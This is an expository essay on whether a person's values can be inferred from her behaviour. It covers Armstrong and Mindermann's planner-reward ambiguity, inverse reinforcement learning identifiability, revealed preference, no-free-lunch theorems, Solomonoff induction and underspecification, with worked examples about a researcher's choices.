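A *policy* is what a person would do in every situation. The reward gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner takes any reward and returns a policy, so it has to contain all of the person's rationality, biases and limitations. A planner and a reward are *compatible* with a person if the planner, given that reward, returns her actual policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy, which is far more than any corpus provides.

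Take again the person who forgets to carry and writes 115 for 68 + 57. At least four pairs are compatible with her sums.

| Reward | Planner | What the pair implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for the true sum, 0 for anything else | aims for the highest reward but forgets to carry | she wants 125 and slips |
| 1 for whatever she writes, 0 for anything else | takes the action with the highest reward | she wants 115 and gets it |
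| −1 for whatever she writes, 0 for anything else | takes the action with the lowest reward | she hates 115 and always does what she hates |
| 0 for everything | ignores the reward and writes what she writes | she wants nothing |

All four pairs give the same answer to every sum she will ever attempt, so watching her do more sums can't separate them. Every possible reward is compatible with her answers, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces those answers anyway. Most people would still choose the top row, and Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the other three degenerate.

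The difference matters to anyone who wants to do more than predict her. A calculator would help her if the top row is right but frustrate her if the second row is right. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does, some compatible reward makes the loss at least half as large as the largest possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the sensible pair

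An observer could try to exclude the absurd pairs by preferring simple explanations. The most general measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. The proof is short:

1. Take the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is, and let K be the length of its program.
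2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. The program now outputs her policy.
3. Add a few lines that turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For the second row of the table, the reward is "1 if the action is the one in the policy, otherwise 0", and the planner is "take the action with the highest reward".

The new program is at most K + c long, where c is the length of the added instructions. These instructions are the same for everybody, so c is tiny compared with K when a person's policy is very complicated.

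A similar argument applies to the reverse of any pair of planner and reward. If the reward is negated and the planner negates it again, the behaviour stays the same. The reversed pair describes a person who wants the opposite of everything she seems to want and acts against those wants. It fits her behaviour exactly as well as the original pair and takes about as long to describe.

The lengths depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages that can express the added instructions briefly, which seems fair. A more serious reservation is that "about as simple" is a loose standard. Solomonoff's simplicity prior roughly halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of program. If the degenerate pairs were 20 bits longer than the sensible pair, the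 sensible pair would be about a million times as probable as each of them under that prior. An observer with this prior would therefore be led to an absurd explanation only if the sensible pair were longer than the degenerate ones, which the theorem alone doesn't establish.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of a person's values and methods is more complex than the simplest accounts that fit her policy. A sensible account has to specify the size of each of her biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy doesn't supply the sizes of such effects, because it doesn't show which behaviour is biased. People's judgements about that vary between cultures and individuals, and sometimes with the order of the questions.

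The conjecture is probably false for some simple agents. The shortest description of a chess program's moves may well be "wants to win, looks three moves ahead", which is also the sensible one. The conjecture is more plausible for people. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes human decisions as the product of many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, rather than as rational choices plus noise. The shortest program that behaves like a particular person might describe her brain without describing what she wants.

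Even where the conjecture is false, the reversed pair remains a problem. Reversing a pair twice gives back the original, so neither version can be singled out as the one with added minus signs. There is therefore no general reason to expect the sensible version to be shorter.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. One could count running time as well as length, but the planner that ignores a zero reward takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude all three degenerate rows of the table. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer could then use one degenerate pair in half of all situations and a different one in the rest, dividing the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

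They conclude that people who agree about each other's mistakes must share assumptions not learned from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*. The principles of charity that Davidson and Lewis proposed are examples.

### Project A or project B

Suppose the researcher has often had to choose between two kinds of project, A and B. She has had about a week to decide each time, and she has always picked A. Here are two hypotheses:

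- She values A. It is worth 6 to her and B is worth 4, and she judges both correctly.
- She values B but makes an error. B is worth 6 to her and A is worth 4, but B's merits are hard to see. After t weeks of thought she rates B at 6 − 4/t.

Under the second hypothesis, she rates B at only 2 after one week, so she picks A, as she does under the first. Her week-long decisions therefore fit both hypotheses equally well. Under the second, however, she would rate the projects equally after two weeks, and after four weeks she would rate B at 5 and pick it. An emulation that thinks for the equivalent of a month will therefore pick A if its builder relied on the first hypothesis and B if its builder relied on the second.

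This situation is likely, because one attraction of an emulation is that it could think for longer than the person had time to. It also differs from the wrong sum, where all four explanations of 115 made the same predictions about everything she would ever do. These two hypotheses make different predictions about what she would do with a month, so someone could find out which is right by giving her the month.

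If that isn't possible, evidence about how she reached her decisions might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She calls with a full house that only one possible hand can beat. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she would probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident play that he held the one hand that beats hers. Her call fits both explanations, but evidence of whether she reasoned from the cards or from Bob's manner would distinguish them.

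If the researcher's notebook showed that she was still finding merits in B when the week ran out, that would favour the second hypothesis. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this kind of evidence works only if the observer knows what the parts of the procedure stand for. That is harder to know for a brain than for a program whose variables have descriptive names.

### Copying her choices without knowing her wants

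On familiar problems, none of this matters to an emulation, which has to reproduce what the researcher does but not her reasons. Every compatible pair returns the same policy, so copying the policy doesn't require choosing between the pairs. If the emulation has a week to choose between A and B, it should pick A.

The reply fails when the options change. Suppose a colleague has already done the month of analysis that project B needs, and offers her a finished plan that makes B's merits obvious. She will take the plan if she values B, but will still pick A if she values A. None of her past choices involved such a plan. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this difficulty with the economist Robert Lucas's criticism of economic forecasting. People adapt their decisions to their circumstances, so a pattern in past decisions may break down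 when a government changes them. A forecaster who knows what people are trying to achieve can work out how they will adapt.

The reply also fails when the emulation has more time or ability than the person. If it has a better memory than she did, its builder has to decide which of her habits were ways of coping with a poor memory and which she would keep. Christiano considers an observer who has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. He thinks that working out what the human wants "remains wide open" even for this observer. He writes that a perfectly accurate model leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther".

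Doing better than the person requires a model of her mistakes, which a builder can't get by the usual method of training for accuracy. The top two rows of the table about sums are equally accurate, but 115 is a mistake under only one of them.

Part of the reply still holds. Many copies of a good researcher, each exactly as good as she is and working under the same conditions, would be well worth having. In principle, making them requires only her policy, but that policy includes her answers to problems unlike any in the corpus. A builder who doesn't have those answers has to infer them, and what the researcher wants is one of the more promising things to infer them from.

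### What stays open when the observer knows the planner

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behaviour, usually avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming a planner. For example, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues infer people's goals even from failed actions by assuming that people plan a little, act, and then plan again. If that assumption is right, a failed attempt is good evidence of the person's goal.

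Even if we know how a person plans, their behaviour doesn't determine their reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that the person plans perfectly, and characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. These always include the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. Ng and Russell chose among the rewards using preferences that the behaviour doesn't justify. They favoured the reward under which the person's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they also favoured rewards that are zero in most situations, and noted that other rules of thumb might work as well.

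Cao and colleagues describe the remaining freedom exactly for a planner that is slightly random. It takes every action sometimes, and takes better actions more often. If someone takes action a in situation s with probability π(a|s), her reward f must have the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the situations that a may lead to)

Here λ measures how random her choices are, γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about the future, and v(s) is the value she places on being in situation s. Cao and colleagues prove that any choice of v gives a reward that explains her behaviour perfectly. This freedom exists because, with n situations and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers, while her behaviour gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each situation add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free.

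Suppose that whenever the researcher lacks a certain instrument, she is equally likely to spend the year building one or writing a paper. Let λ be 1 and γ be 0.9. If she values having the instrument and lacking it equally, the formula implies that she enjoys building as much as writing. If she values having it 2 points more, the formula implies that she enjoys building 1.8 points less and puts up with it for the sake of later work. Now suppose her laboratory is about to close and she could not keep the instrument. If she enjoys both activities equally, she still builds half the time. If she enjoys building 1.8 points less, her odds of building are e^(−1.8), or about 0.17, so she builds about one time in seven.

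Observing her in both circumstances would distinguish the two accounts, and Cao and colleagues prove a more general result. If a person with a fixed reward acts in two environments that differ enough, or with two different degrees of patience, her behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect her choices. Someone building a person-model may therefore learn more about her aims from a corpus that covers both short contracts and tenure than from one twice as long written in a single secure job.

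However, the result holds only under strict conditions. Her values have to stay the same while her circumstances change, and small errors in estimating her behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward if the two environments are nearly alike. The observer also has to know the planner. If the planner is unknown, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem still applies, and watching her in more environments may not solve it.

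In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) examine what happens when someone learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another. They confirm that ambiguity about the reward is often harmless if the environment stays the same, because most kinds of data are enough to find the best policy for the environment they came from. That guarantee can fail if the probabilities of each action's outcomes change.

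Suppose the researcher is moderately keen, at 0.5, on trials that have an even chance of success. She may value a success at 1 and a failure at 0 because she likes to see systems work, or the reverse because she likes to find out how they break. Both average 0.5 at even odds. But for a new kind of trial that succeeds nine times in ten, her keenness would be 0.9 under the first account and 0.1 under the second. If she valued success at −9 and failure at 10, the average at even odds would still be 0.5, but her keenness on the new trial would be −7.1.

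Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the odds have changed, one can choose a reward that fits all the old behaviour and implies any preference one likes about the new actions. The proof requires rewards that attach to outcomes, which seems a reasonable way to describe a researcher who cares how her trials turn out. They add that if the new environment consists of situations very different from the old ones, as is nearly the case for a problem unlike any in the corpus, the learned reward will depend mostly on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm.

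Asking her to compare outcomes directly would reveal much more. In their analysis, comparisons between short stretches of possible events determine the reward for everything that can happen, provided that people make random errors in a particular way. The errors help because people make more of them when two outcomes are close in value. If she prefers one outcome nine times in ten, the comparisons therefore indicate the size of the gap as well as the order, whereas they would give only the order if she always preferred it. But a real person's errors may not follow the assumed pattern, and all these results assume unlimited data.

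### Theory, experiment and a budget

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1930s under the name *revealed preference*. They often work out which new choices are possible under at least one account of a person's wants that fits the observed choices, instead of selecting a single account.

Suppose the researcher once had ten months to divide between theory and experiment, when a unit of either took one month, and she did 5 units of each. Now a unit of theory takes two months, a unit of experiment still takes one, and she has fifteen months. Here are three accounts of her that fit the earlier choice:

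| What she wants | Theory | Experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed proportions: a unit of one is useless without a unit of the other | 5 | 5 |
| Equal shares: she divides her time evenly between the two | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Perfect substitutes: a unit of one is as good as a unit of the other | 0 | 15 |

All three belong to a family that economists describe with a single number, σ, which measures how readily a person swaps one thing for another. Here she chooses 15/(2 + 2^σ) units of theory. Fixed proportions correspond to σ = 0, equal shares to σ = 1, and perfect substitutes to the limit as σ grows. When she can trade the two kinds of work one for one, 5 units of each is a best choice for every value of σ, so her earlier choice gives no information about σ.

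It does contain some information about the new choice. Her old plan would now take 2 × 5 + 5 = 15 months, so she could repeat it, and if she picks something else she must like it at least as much. Suppose the new plan would have taken less than ten months at the old costs. She could then have had it the first time, with time left over to do more, so the old plan must have been better. To be consistent, she has to pick a new plan that would have taken at least ten months. If she does x units of theory, she has time for 15 − 2x units of experiment, and so

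x + (15 − 2x) ≥ 10, which means x ≤ 5.

She could fit in up to 7.5 units of theory, but anything above 5 would contradict her earlier choice. The observer can therefore bound the amount she will choose between 0 and 5 units without knowing σ or anything else about her tastes.

The general rule is the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, which Hal Varian introduced in 1982. A person breaks it if her choices form a circle, in which she picks each plan when she could have afforded the next, and picks the last when the first would have cost less. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, prove the main theorem, which Sydney Afriat published in 1967. If a finite record of choices contains no such circle, some set of wants in which more is better can explain every choice. So only a circle can refute the hypothesis that she is pursuing something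 consistently.

Crawford and De Rock explain in *Empirical Revealed Preference* (2013) that more evidence narrows the range. Suppose she also once had eighteen months, when a unit of theory took three months and a unit of experiment took one, and she did 3 units of theory and 9 of experiment. She could repeat that plan now in fifteen months, so by the same reasoning her new plan must be one that would have taken at least eighteen months then. That gives 3x + (15 − 2x) ≥ 18, so x is at least 3. The range for theory is now 3 to 5 units.

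The range is narrow because the new problem lies between two old ones. A unit of theory takes twice as long as a unit of experiment in the new problem, and it took equally long in one old problem and three times as long in the other. If theory took six times as long as experiment and she had 27 months, the same two records would show only that she would do between 0 and 3 units of theory. She wouldn't do more theory than before, but she might give it up entirely. Beyond the range of the records, the method limits her choice on only one side, even though it assumes that she is perfectly consistent.

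These ranges come from assumptions about both the reward and the planner. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that an observer can't rule anything out from the record without assuming something like "more is better", since a person who is indifferent to everything, the economist's version of the zero reward, might choose anything. The observer also has to know what else the person could have chosen. Anyone can look up the prices shoppers face, but a list of publications doesn't show how many months the rejected projects would have taken.

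The assumption that she makes no mistakes is just as important. Economists can relax it by counting a plan as rejected only if it would have taken, say, at most 90 per cent of the time she used. In the example, both old plans would take exactly fifteen months in the new problem, and 90 per cent of fifteen is 13.5, so neither counts. The limits of 3 and 5 then disappear, and theory could be anywhere from 0 to 7.5 units. The example is unusually sensitive to this change because the old plans only just fit into the fifteen months. If she had a few more months to use, the old plans would still count as rejected under the looser standard, and some of the limits would return.

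## Theorems on whether any prior is privileged

A builder who has to add an assumption to the corpus would like it to be the right one. Several theorems bear on whether a right one exists, meaning a prior that everyone ought to start from before knowing anything about the person.

### Eight rules that fit five observations

Suppose the researcher's problems come in eight kinds, and on each kind she either always experiments or always argues. A rule about her is then a yes/no function on eight inputs, and there are 2^8, or 256, such rules. Her papers cover kinds 1 to 5, and she experimented on all of them. Kinds 6, 7 and 8 involve failures that can happen only once. The papers fix five of the eight answers, which leaves 2^3, or 8, rules that fit:

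| Rule | Kind 6 | Kind 7 | Kind 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | experiment | experiment | experiment |
| 2 | experiment | experiment | argue |
| 3 | experiment | argue | experiment |
| 4 | experiment | argue | argue |
| 5 | argue | experiment | experiment |
| 6 | argue | experiment | argue |
| 7 | argue | argue | experiment |
| 8 | argue | argue | argue |

In each column, four rules predict that she will experiment and four predict that she will argue. If all the rules are equally probable, the chance that she experiments on kind 6 is one half, the same as before anyone read a paper. Papers on kinds 6 and 7 wouldn't help with kind 8 either, because they would leave two rules that disagree about it.

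Every method of guessing gets the same average score. A reader who predicts three more experiments gets all three right under one rule, two right under three rules, one right under three rules and none right under the last, for an average of 1.5 out of 3. A reader who predicts that she will do the opposite of whatever she has done so far also averages 1.5. David Wolpert proved a general version in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). Averaged equally over all possible functions, every learning method has the same expected error on inputs it hasn't seen. People call results of this kind *no-free-lunch theorems*.

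The result depends on weighting all 256 rules equally, which is itself a prior, and a rather strange one. It amounts to believing that she settled each kind of problem by tossing a fair coin. This assumes from the start that her papers contain no information about kind 6, which few people who had read them would accept.

Giving every rule equal probability is only one way to be even-handed. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of drawing 1,000 balls from an urn. We can give equal probability to every possible number of black balls or to every possible sequence of draws, and the second choice puts nearly all the probability close to 500 black balls. The same choice arises with the researcher. If we give equal probability to each number of kinds, from 0 to 8, on which she might experiment, and divide it equally among the rules with that number, then "She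 experiments on everything" starts with a probability of 1/9 instead of 1/256. After we learn that she experiments on five kinds out of five, the probability that she experiments on kind 6 is 6/7.

A probability of 6/7 looks more sensible than one half, but this prior would give 6/7 whatever kind 6 was like, because it treats the kinds as interchangeable. Anyone who takes seriously the hypothesis that she experiments only where failure can be repeated will reject this prior.

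Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald, in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2021), reply that Wolpert's result concerns methods that take only data as input. Many standard methods also take a set of hypotheses from the user, and can be justified relative to that set. This explains how good learning methods can exist, but the user still has to choose the set. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), argue that real problems produce simple data far more often than equal weighting would suggest, and that neural networks have the same bias towards simplicity. If so, there is some reason to use a prior that favours simplicity, provided that someone can define simplicity.

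### Simplicity in bits

*Description length* is the usual way to put a number on it. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, score a hypothesis H on data D as

|H| + |D:H|

where |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, and |D:H| is the number needed to write down the data with the hypothesis's help. A hypothesis that makes the data twice as probable saves one bit on |D:H|.

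Suppose the data are the researcher's choices of method in her forty papers. The hypothesis "She tosses a coin" takes few bits to state but leaves 40 bits of data to write down. A list of all forty choices takes about 40 bits to state and leaves no data to write down. "She always experiments" has the best score because it takes few bits to state and also leaves no data to write down. The score therefore penalises both vague hypotheses and those that memorise the data.

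When two hypotheses fit equally well, |D:H| is the same for both and only |H| separates them. |H| depends on the code in which the hypotheses are written, and someone has to choose that code. Abudy and colleagues wrote neural network weights as fractions because they wanted the code to agree with people's intuitions about which numbers are simple. In their code, 0.1 is simple because it is 1/10, while the smaller number 0.02234 is complicated because it is 1117/50,000. A naive binary code would make 1/10 awkward, since it has no exact form in binary floating point.

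Abudy and colleagues started from small networks that already handled an artificial language perfectly, then used a genetic algorithm to mutate them and select the best-scoring ones. On a toy fragment of English, the network chosen by description length with this code came within 2.0 per cent of the best possible test score. Two standard penalties on large weights gave networks that were 12.6 and 21.0 per cent worse than the best possible score.

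The method can also simplify too much. On a language of matched parentheses and square brackets, it replaced a perfect network that took 579 bits to describe with one that took 327. The smaller network needed about 9 more bits to encode the training data, so its total was much lower, but it was 2.0 per cent worse on the test. Abudy and colleagues could see this because they had written the grammar and knew the right answers, whereas nobody has such a grammar for the researcher.

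### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed a more general code in the 1960s, in which computer programs describe everything. Imagine feeding a universal computer, one that can run any program, with random coin flips in place of a program. Solomonoff's probability for some data x is the chance that the output begins with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over the programs p whose output begins with x

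The sum includes only programs with no superfluous bits at the end.

In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) derives this formula from an equal weighting. Suppose every program of 100 bits is equally probable. If 20 bits are enough to produce x, the other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 of the 2^100 programs begin with those 20 bits, a share of 2^(−20). An explanation that needs 25 bits gets a share of 2^(−25), 32 times smaller. Short explanations are favoured simply because there are more ways to complete them.

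This is Hutter's answer to the no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert weighted functions equally, while Solomonoff in effect weighted programs equally. The answer works in the sense that a predictor with Solomonoff's prior can learn from her papers. But it replaces one equal weighting with another, and preferring the new one needs a separate justification.

As a prior over hypotheses, the rule gives each hypothesis H a probability of about 2^(−K(H)), where K(H) is the Kolmogorov complexity of H. Every computable hypothesis gets some probability, so enough evidence can establish any of them. Nobody can calculate K exactly, so a builder would have to approximate it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* calls the prior "completely objective", but K depends on the choice of universal computer.

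### What a change of language can do

The *invariance theorem* limits that dependence. Suppose putting a translator of c1 bits in front of any description in language B makes it a description in language A. Then the shortest description of a hypothesis in A is at most c1 bits longer than the shortest in B. If the translator in the other direction takes c2 bits, the shortest description in B is at most c2 bits longer than the shortest in A. Both c1 and c2 are the same for every hypothesis, however complicated.

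The odds between two hypotheses depend on the difference between their lengths, which may be small even when both are long. A few bits of translation can therefore affect the odds even when they are negligible next to a description a million bits long. Moving from A to B can lengthen one hypothesis by up to c2 bits and shorten the other by up to c1. Each bit is a factor of two, so the odds can shift by a factor of up to 2^(c1 + c2). If translation takes 5 bits each way, that is 2^10, or 1,024.

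| | Bits for "rigorous everywhere" | Bits for "rigorous in her own field" | Prior odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language A | 20 | 25 | 32 to 1 for "everywhere" |
| Language B | 25 | 20 | 32 to 1 for "in her own field" |

Both languages can be ordinary. Someone who thinks of rigour as a character trait will have a short word for a person who is rigorous everywhere. A sociologist who thinks people learn rigour one field at a time may have a short word for rigour learned in a single field, and need a longer phrase for the rare person who is rigorous in every field.

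This restates in bits Goodman's point that simplicity depends on which words you start with. The invariance theorem adds a limit on how much the choice of words can matter, so a finite amount of evidence can always overcome that choice. A paper that is twice as probable under one rule as under the other provides one bit of evidence, and ten such papers offset a factor of 1,024 in the prior. But a paper that fits both rules equally provides no evidence for choosing between them.

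Translators between real programming languages are much longer than five bits, and Hutter concedes that predictions for data shorter than a typical translator "can be arbitrary". He suggests adding all of our scientific background knowledge to the data, so that the data are long enough for the choice of computer to matter less.

That seems like good advice, and starting from a language model is a crude way to follow it. It helps to the extent that the background contains evidence about the question, such as the records of researchers who changed fields. That evidence would move two readers with different priors towards the same answer, without showing that either prior was privileged.

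### A guarantee that needs the author to keep writing

The best argument for Solomonoff's prior is a theorem about its mistakes. A predictor sees a sequence one item at a time. Before each item it gives a probability to every possibility, and afterwards it sees what the item was. If a program of K bits generates the sequence, the probabilities that Solomonoff's predictor gives to wrong items add up to at most

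K × ln 2, or about 0.69 × K,

even if the sequence never ends. When the process that generates the data, μ, is partly random, Solomonoff proved a similar bound. The expected squared differences between the predicted and the true probabilities add up to at most K(μ) × ln 2, plus a constant. Hutter shows that no other prior that a short program can compute gives a bound that is better by more than a constant.

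The theorem doesn't require later items to resemble earlier ones. It would cover a researcher who moved to an unrelated field, as long as somebody kept showing the predictor what she did there.

An emulation of an absent author lacks that. If a 25-bit rule generates her choices of method, the bound is 25 × 0.69, or about 17 mistakes in total. A predictor that did well on her forty papers may have made hardly any of them, so nearly all 17 could still fall on new problems, including the first. Hutter says that for a fixed number of observations the total bound gives "no guarantee on the next instance".

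The bound on the total also doesn't hold if she never answers, because the theorem assumes that each mistake is followed by a correction that makes similar mistakes less likely. Without corrections, an emulation that wrongly experiments on kind 6 can make the same mistake a hundred times. Scorzato notes that Goodman's riddle also affects claims about what would have happened, because they depend on which of the fitting models one is prepared to use. The riddle therefore applies to claims about what an absent author would have written.

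Hutter also bounds future errors by roughly the number of bits about the true process that the data so far don't contain. He imagines a sequence that repeats one image whose description takes a million bits. The bound on total errors allows hundreds of thousands, but after the predictor has seen the image once, almost nothing remains to be learned, and the bound on future errors is small. A rich corpus might likewise leave only a few bits about the researcher unknown, but one of them may be whether she would run a trial that nobody can repeat, and a single error about that might matter. This bound also assumes that someone corrects the predictor as it goes along.

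Some learning theorems do without feedback. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, presents one that Leslie Valiant proved in 1984. A learner considers a set of N hypotheses, one of which is true, and sees m randomly chosen examples. If

m = (1/ε) × ln(N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits all the examples is right about at least a fraction 1 − ε of further cases from the same source. With the 256 rules about the researcher, an error rate of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the formula gives 86 problems.

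Valiant's theorem doesn't contradict Wolpert. Eighty-six random problems will include nearly every kind that comes up often, and a rule can be wrong about a kind that never comes up and still be 90 per cent accurate. Aaronson thinks the most serious drawback of Valiant's model is its assumption that the examples and the test problems come from the same source. He writes that the model describes a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems, but not an Einstein making predictions about phenomena unlike anything yet observed. A copy of a researcher is supposed to help with new kinds of problems, so Valiant's theorem gives little assurance that the copy's answers will be right.

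### Whether universal induction handles grue

Aaronson thinks complexity theory contributes something to Goodman's riddle without solving it. If a language has "grue" and "bleen" but no "green" or "blue", its speakers can define "green" once and use the new word from then on. The definition adds a fixed number of bits, which matters less as what they describe becomes more complicated. Aaronson therefore calls grue a "small-n effect", where n is the size of the learning problem. He contrasts it with a real difference in expressive power, which a change of vocabulary would not remove. For example, Newton's mechanics might look as unwieldy as Ptolemy's epicycles to someone who had never heard of differential equations.

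Aaronson is right that a strange vocabulary can't make a learnable subject unlearnable. But the fixed number of bits that a vocabulary can add to a description is decisive when choosing between two particular models of a person. If each model takes about a million bits to describe and the vocabulary makes one five bits shorter than the other, that tiny fraction of the length changes the odds by a factor of 32. Aaronson accepts that vocabulary could matter when someone uses simplicity to predict the colour of emeralds. He thinks the remaining puzzle, why green goes with "the grain of the world" and grue goes against it, is more about the world than about human concepts.

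His remark about expressive power may be more useful to a builder. A builder with no concept of irreversible failure would have to state the rule "she experiments only where failure can be repeated" as a long list of cases, and so would give it a very low prior. That gap in the builder's concepts would be worth fixing whichever prior one prefers.

Hutter (2009) makes a more ambitious claim in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, where he lists grue among the problems he believes Solomonoff's theory overcomes. He admits that the arguments probably won't convince the scientific world yet and that a fuller discussion might uncover a catch. He doesn't work through the grue case there, but his other results suggest how the argument would go.

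If we write 1 for a green emerald and 0 for a blue one, then after n green emeralds in a row, Solomonoff's predictor gives the next one a probability of about 2^(−K(n)) of being blue, up to a constant factor. It therefore gives a switch after 1,000,000 emeralds a slightly higher probability than a switch after 982,093, because the rounder number is easier to describe, but both probabilities are very small. The sum of these probabilities over all n is finite, so a language with grue built in can make the predictor favor blue at one date, or at several, but not at every date. If the emeralds keep turning out green, the predictor will eventually favor green, whatever language it started with.

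This is a good answer for a collector of emeralds, and better than most of the philosophical ones, because the collector can keep observing past the dates when the hypotheses start to disagree. But a corpus stops at one date, and what a predictor expects at a particular date can still depend on the constant factor, and therefore on the language.

So a privileged prior would need a privileged language. Hutter calls the search for "natural" universal computers the most important open problem in universal induction. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2006), Markus Müller tried letting computers emulate one another at random and counting a computer as natural if the others end up emulating it often. He proved that no stable set of frequencies exists when every universal computer takes part, so this procedure can't choose the language. Restricting it to a smaller class of computers may help,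 but somebody would have to choose that class.

Sterkenburg goes further in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016). He rewrites Solomonoff's method as ordinary Bayesian prediction and argues that it gives no justification for preferring simple hypotheses. In his view, the method instead assumes that an effective procedure, roughly one that a computer could carry out, generates the data. This assumption is mild and plausible, but it doesn't help choose between models of the researcher, because a computer could follow "rigorous everywhere", "rigorous in her own field" or even "rigissive".

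### Priors that are right for something

A prior can still be the right one for a particular population. Suppose that among researchers with records like hers, seven in ten ran an experiment when they first met a failure that could happen only once. A forecaster who gives each of them a probability q of experimenting has an average squared error of

0.21 + (q − 0.7)².

Reader A, who said 0.6, would score 0.22. Reader B, who said 0.2, would score 0.46. A forecaster who says 0.7 would score 0.21, the best possible score without more information about the individuals. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think a method can be justified in this sense, relative to assumptions that somebody supplies, and here a survey could supply them.

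An emulation's purpose can settle what it should do even when readers disagree about the probabilities. Suppose running an irreversible trial that she would have refused is 100 times worse than writing an argument where she would have experimented. The emulation should then experiment only if the probability that she would is above 100/101, or about 0.99. Readers A and B both put the probability far lower, so both would have the emulation write the argument. This is a reason to act as if she were cautious, but it isn't evidence that she is, so an emulation with that caution written into its prior would claim to know her opinion.

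The survey also requires deciding who counts as having a record like hers. Suppose she once worked with explosives, and only three in ten researchers with that background went on to experiment. Then 0.3 is the right prior for that narrower group, but she belongs to the wider group too. The narrower group is usually more informative, as long as it has enough people in it. The narrowest group contains only her, and it provides no frequency to use as a prior, because nobody has seen her face a failure that could happen only once.

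## Experiments that train the same model repeatedly on the same data

When a builder fine-tunes a language model on the researcher's papers, the training procedure supplies the prior. The builder can study that prior by training the model again on the same papers and checking whether it gives the same answer about a failure that can happen only once. Training uses random numbers, usually to set some of the starting weights and to shuffle the examples. A single number, the *random seed*, determines all of these random numbers. With a new seed, the same code and data produce a different network.

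The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2018 to 2020. Their models were tiny by current standards, and none imitated a particular person's writing. But the experiments show, under controlled conditions, how a network generalizes when several rules fit its training data.

### Equal test scores, unequal behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the problem *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on unseen examples from the same source as their training data but behave differently elsewhere.

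The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model, which involves no neural network. In this model, an infected person at first infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days, so cases initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. This difference can be estimated from the early case counts, but β and D can't be estimated separately. If the rate is 0.2, for instance, β could be 0.3 with D at 10 days, or 0.7 with D at 2 days. Both pairs fit the early counts equally well, but about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and less than 5 per cent with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fit such a model by starting from a guess at D and gradually improving it, the forecast depended on the starting guess.

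The researchers trained the same neural network several times, changing only the seed or a similar detail, and confirmed that the resulting models scored almost equally on ordinary tests. They then applied *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to reveal how a model reaches its answers. The ordinary score did not predict the stress-test score, so a builder could not simply keep the model with the best ordinary score.

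One experiment used 50 separately trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies labelled 75.9 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

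Another experiment used 15 networks that predict kidney injury from hospital records. These records reflect how the hospital operates as well as the patient's condition, because doctors order extra blood tests, at unusual hours, for patients who worry them. All 15 networks had similar scores in ordinary testing. D'Amour and colleagues then shifted the recorded times of day and deleted the blood tests that don't bear directly on the diagnosis. The networks' accuracy fell by different amounts. Two networks that differed only in their seed each changed many of their decisions, but mostly different ones.

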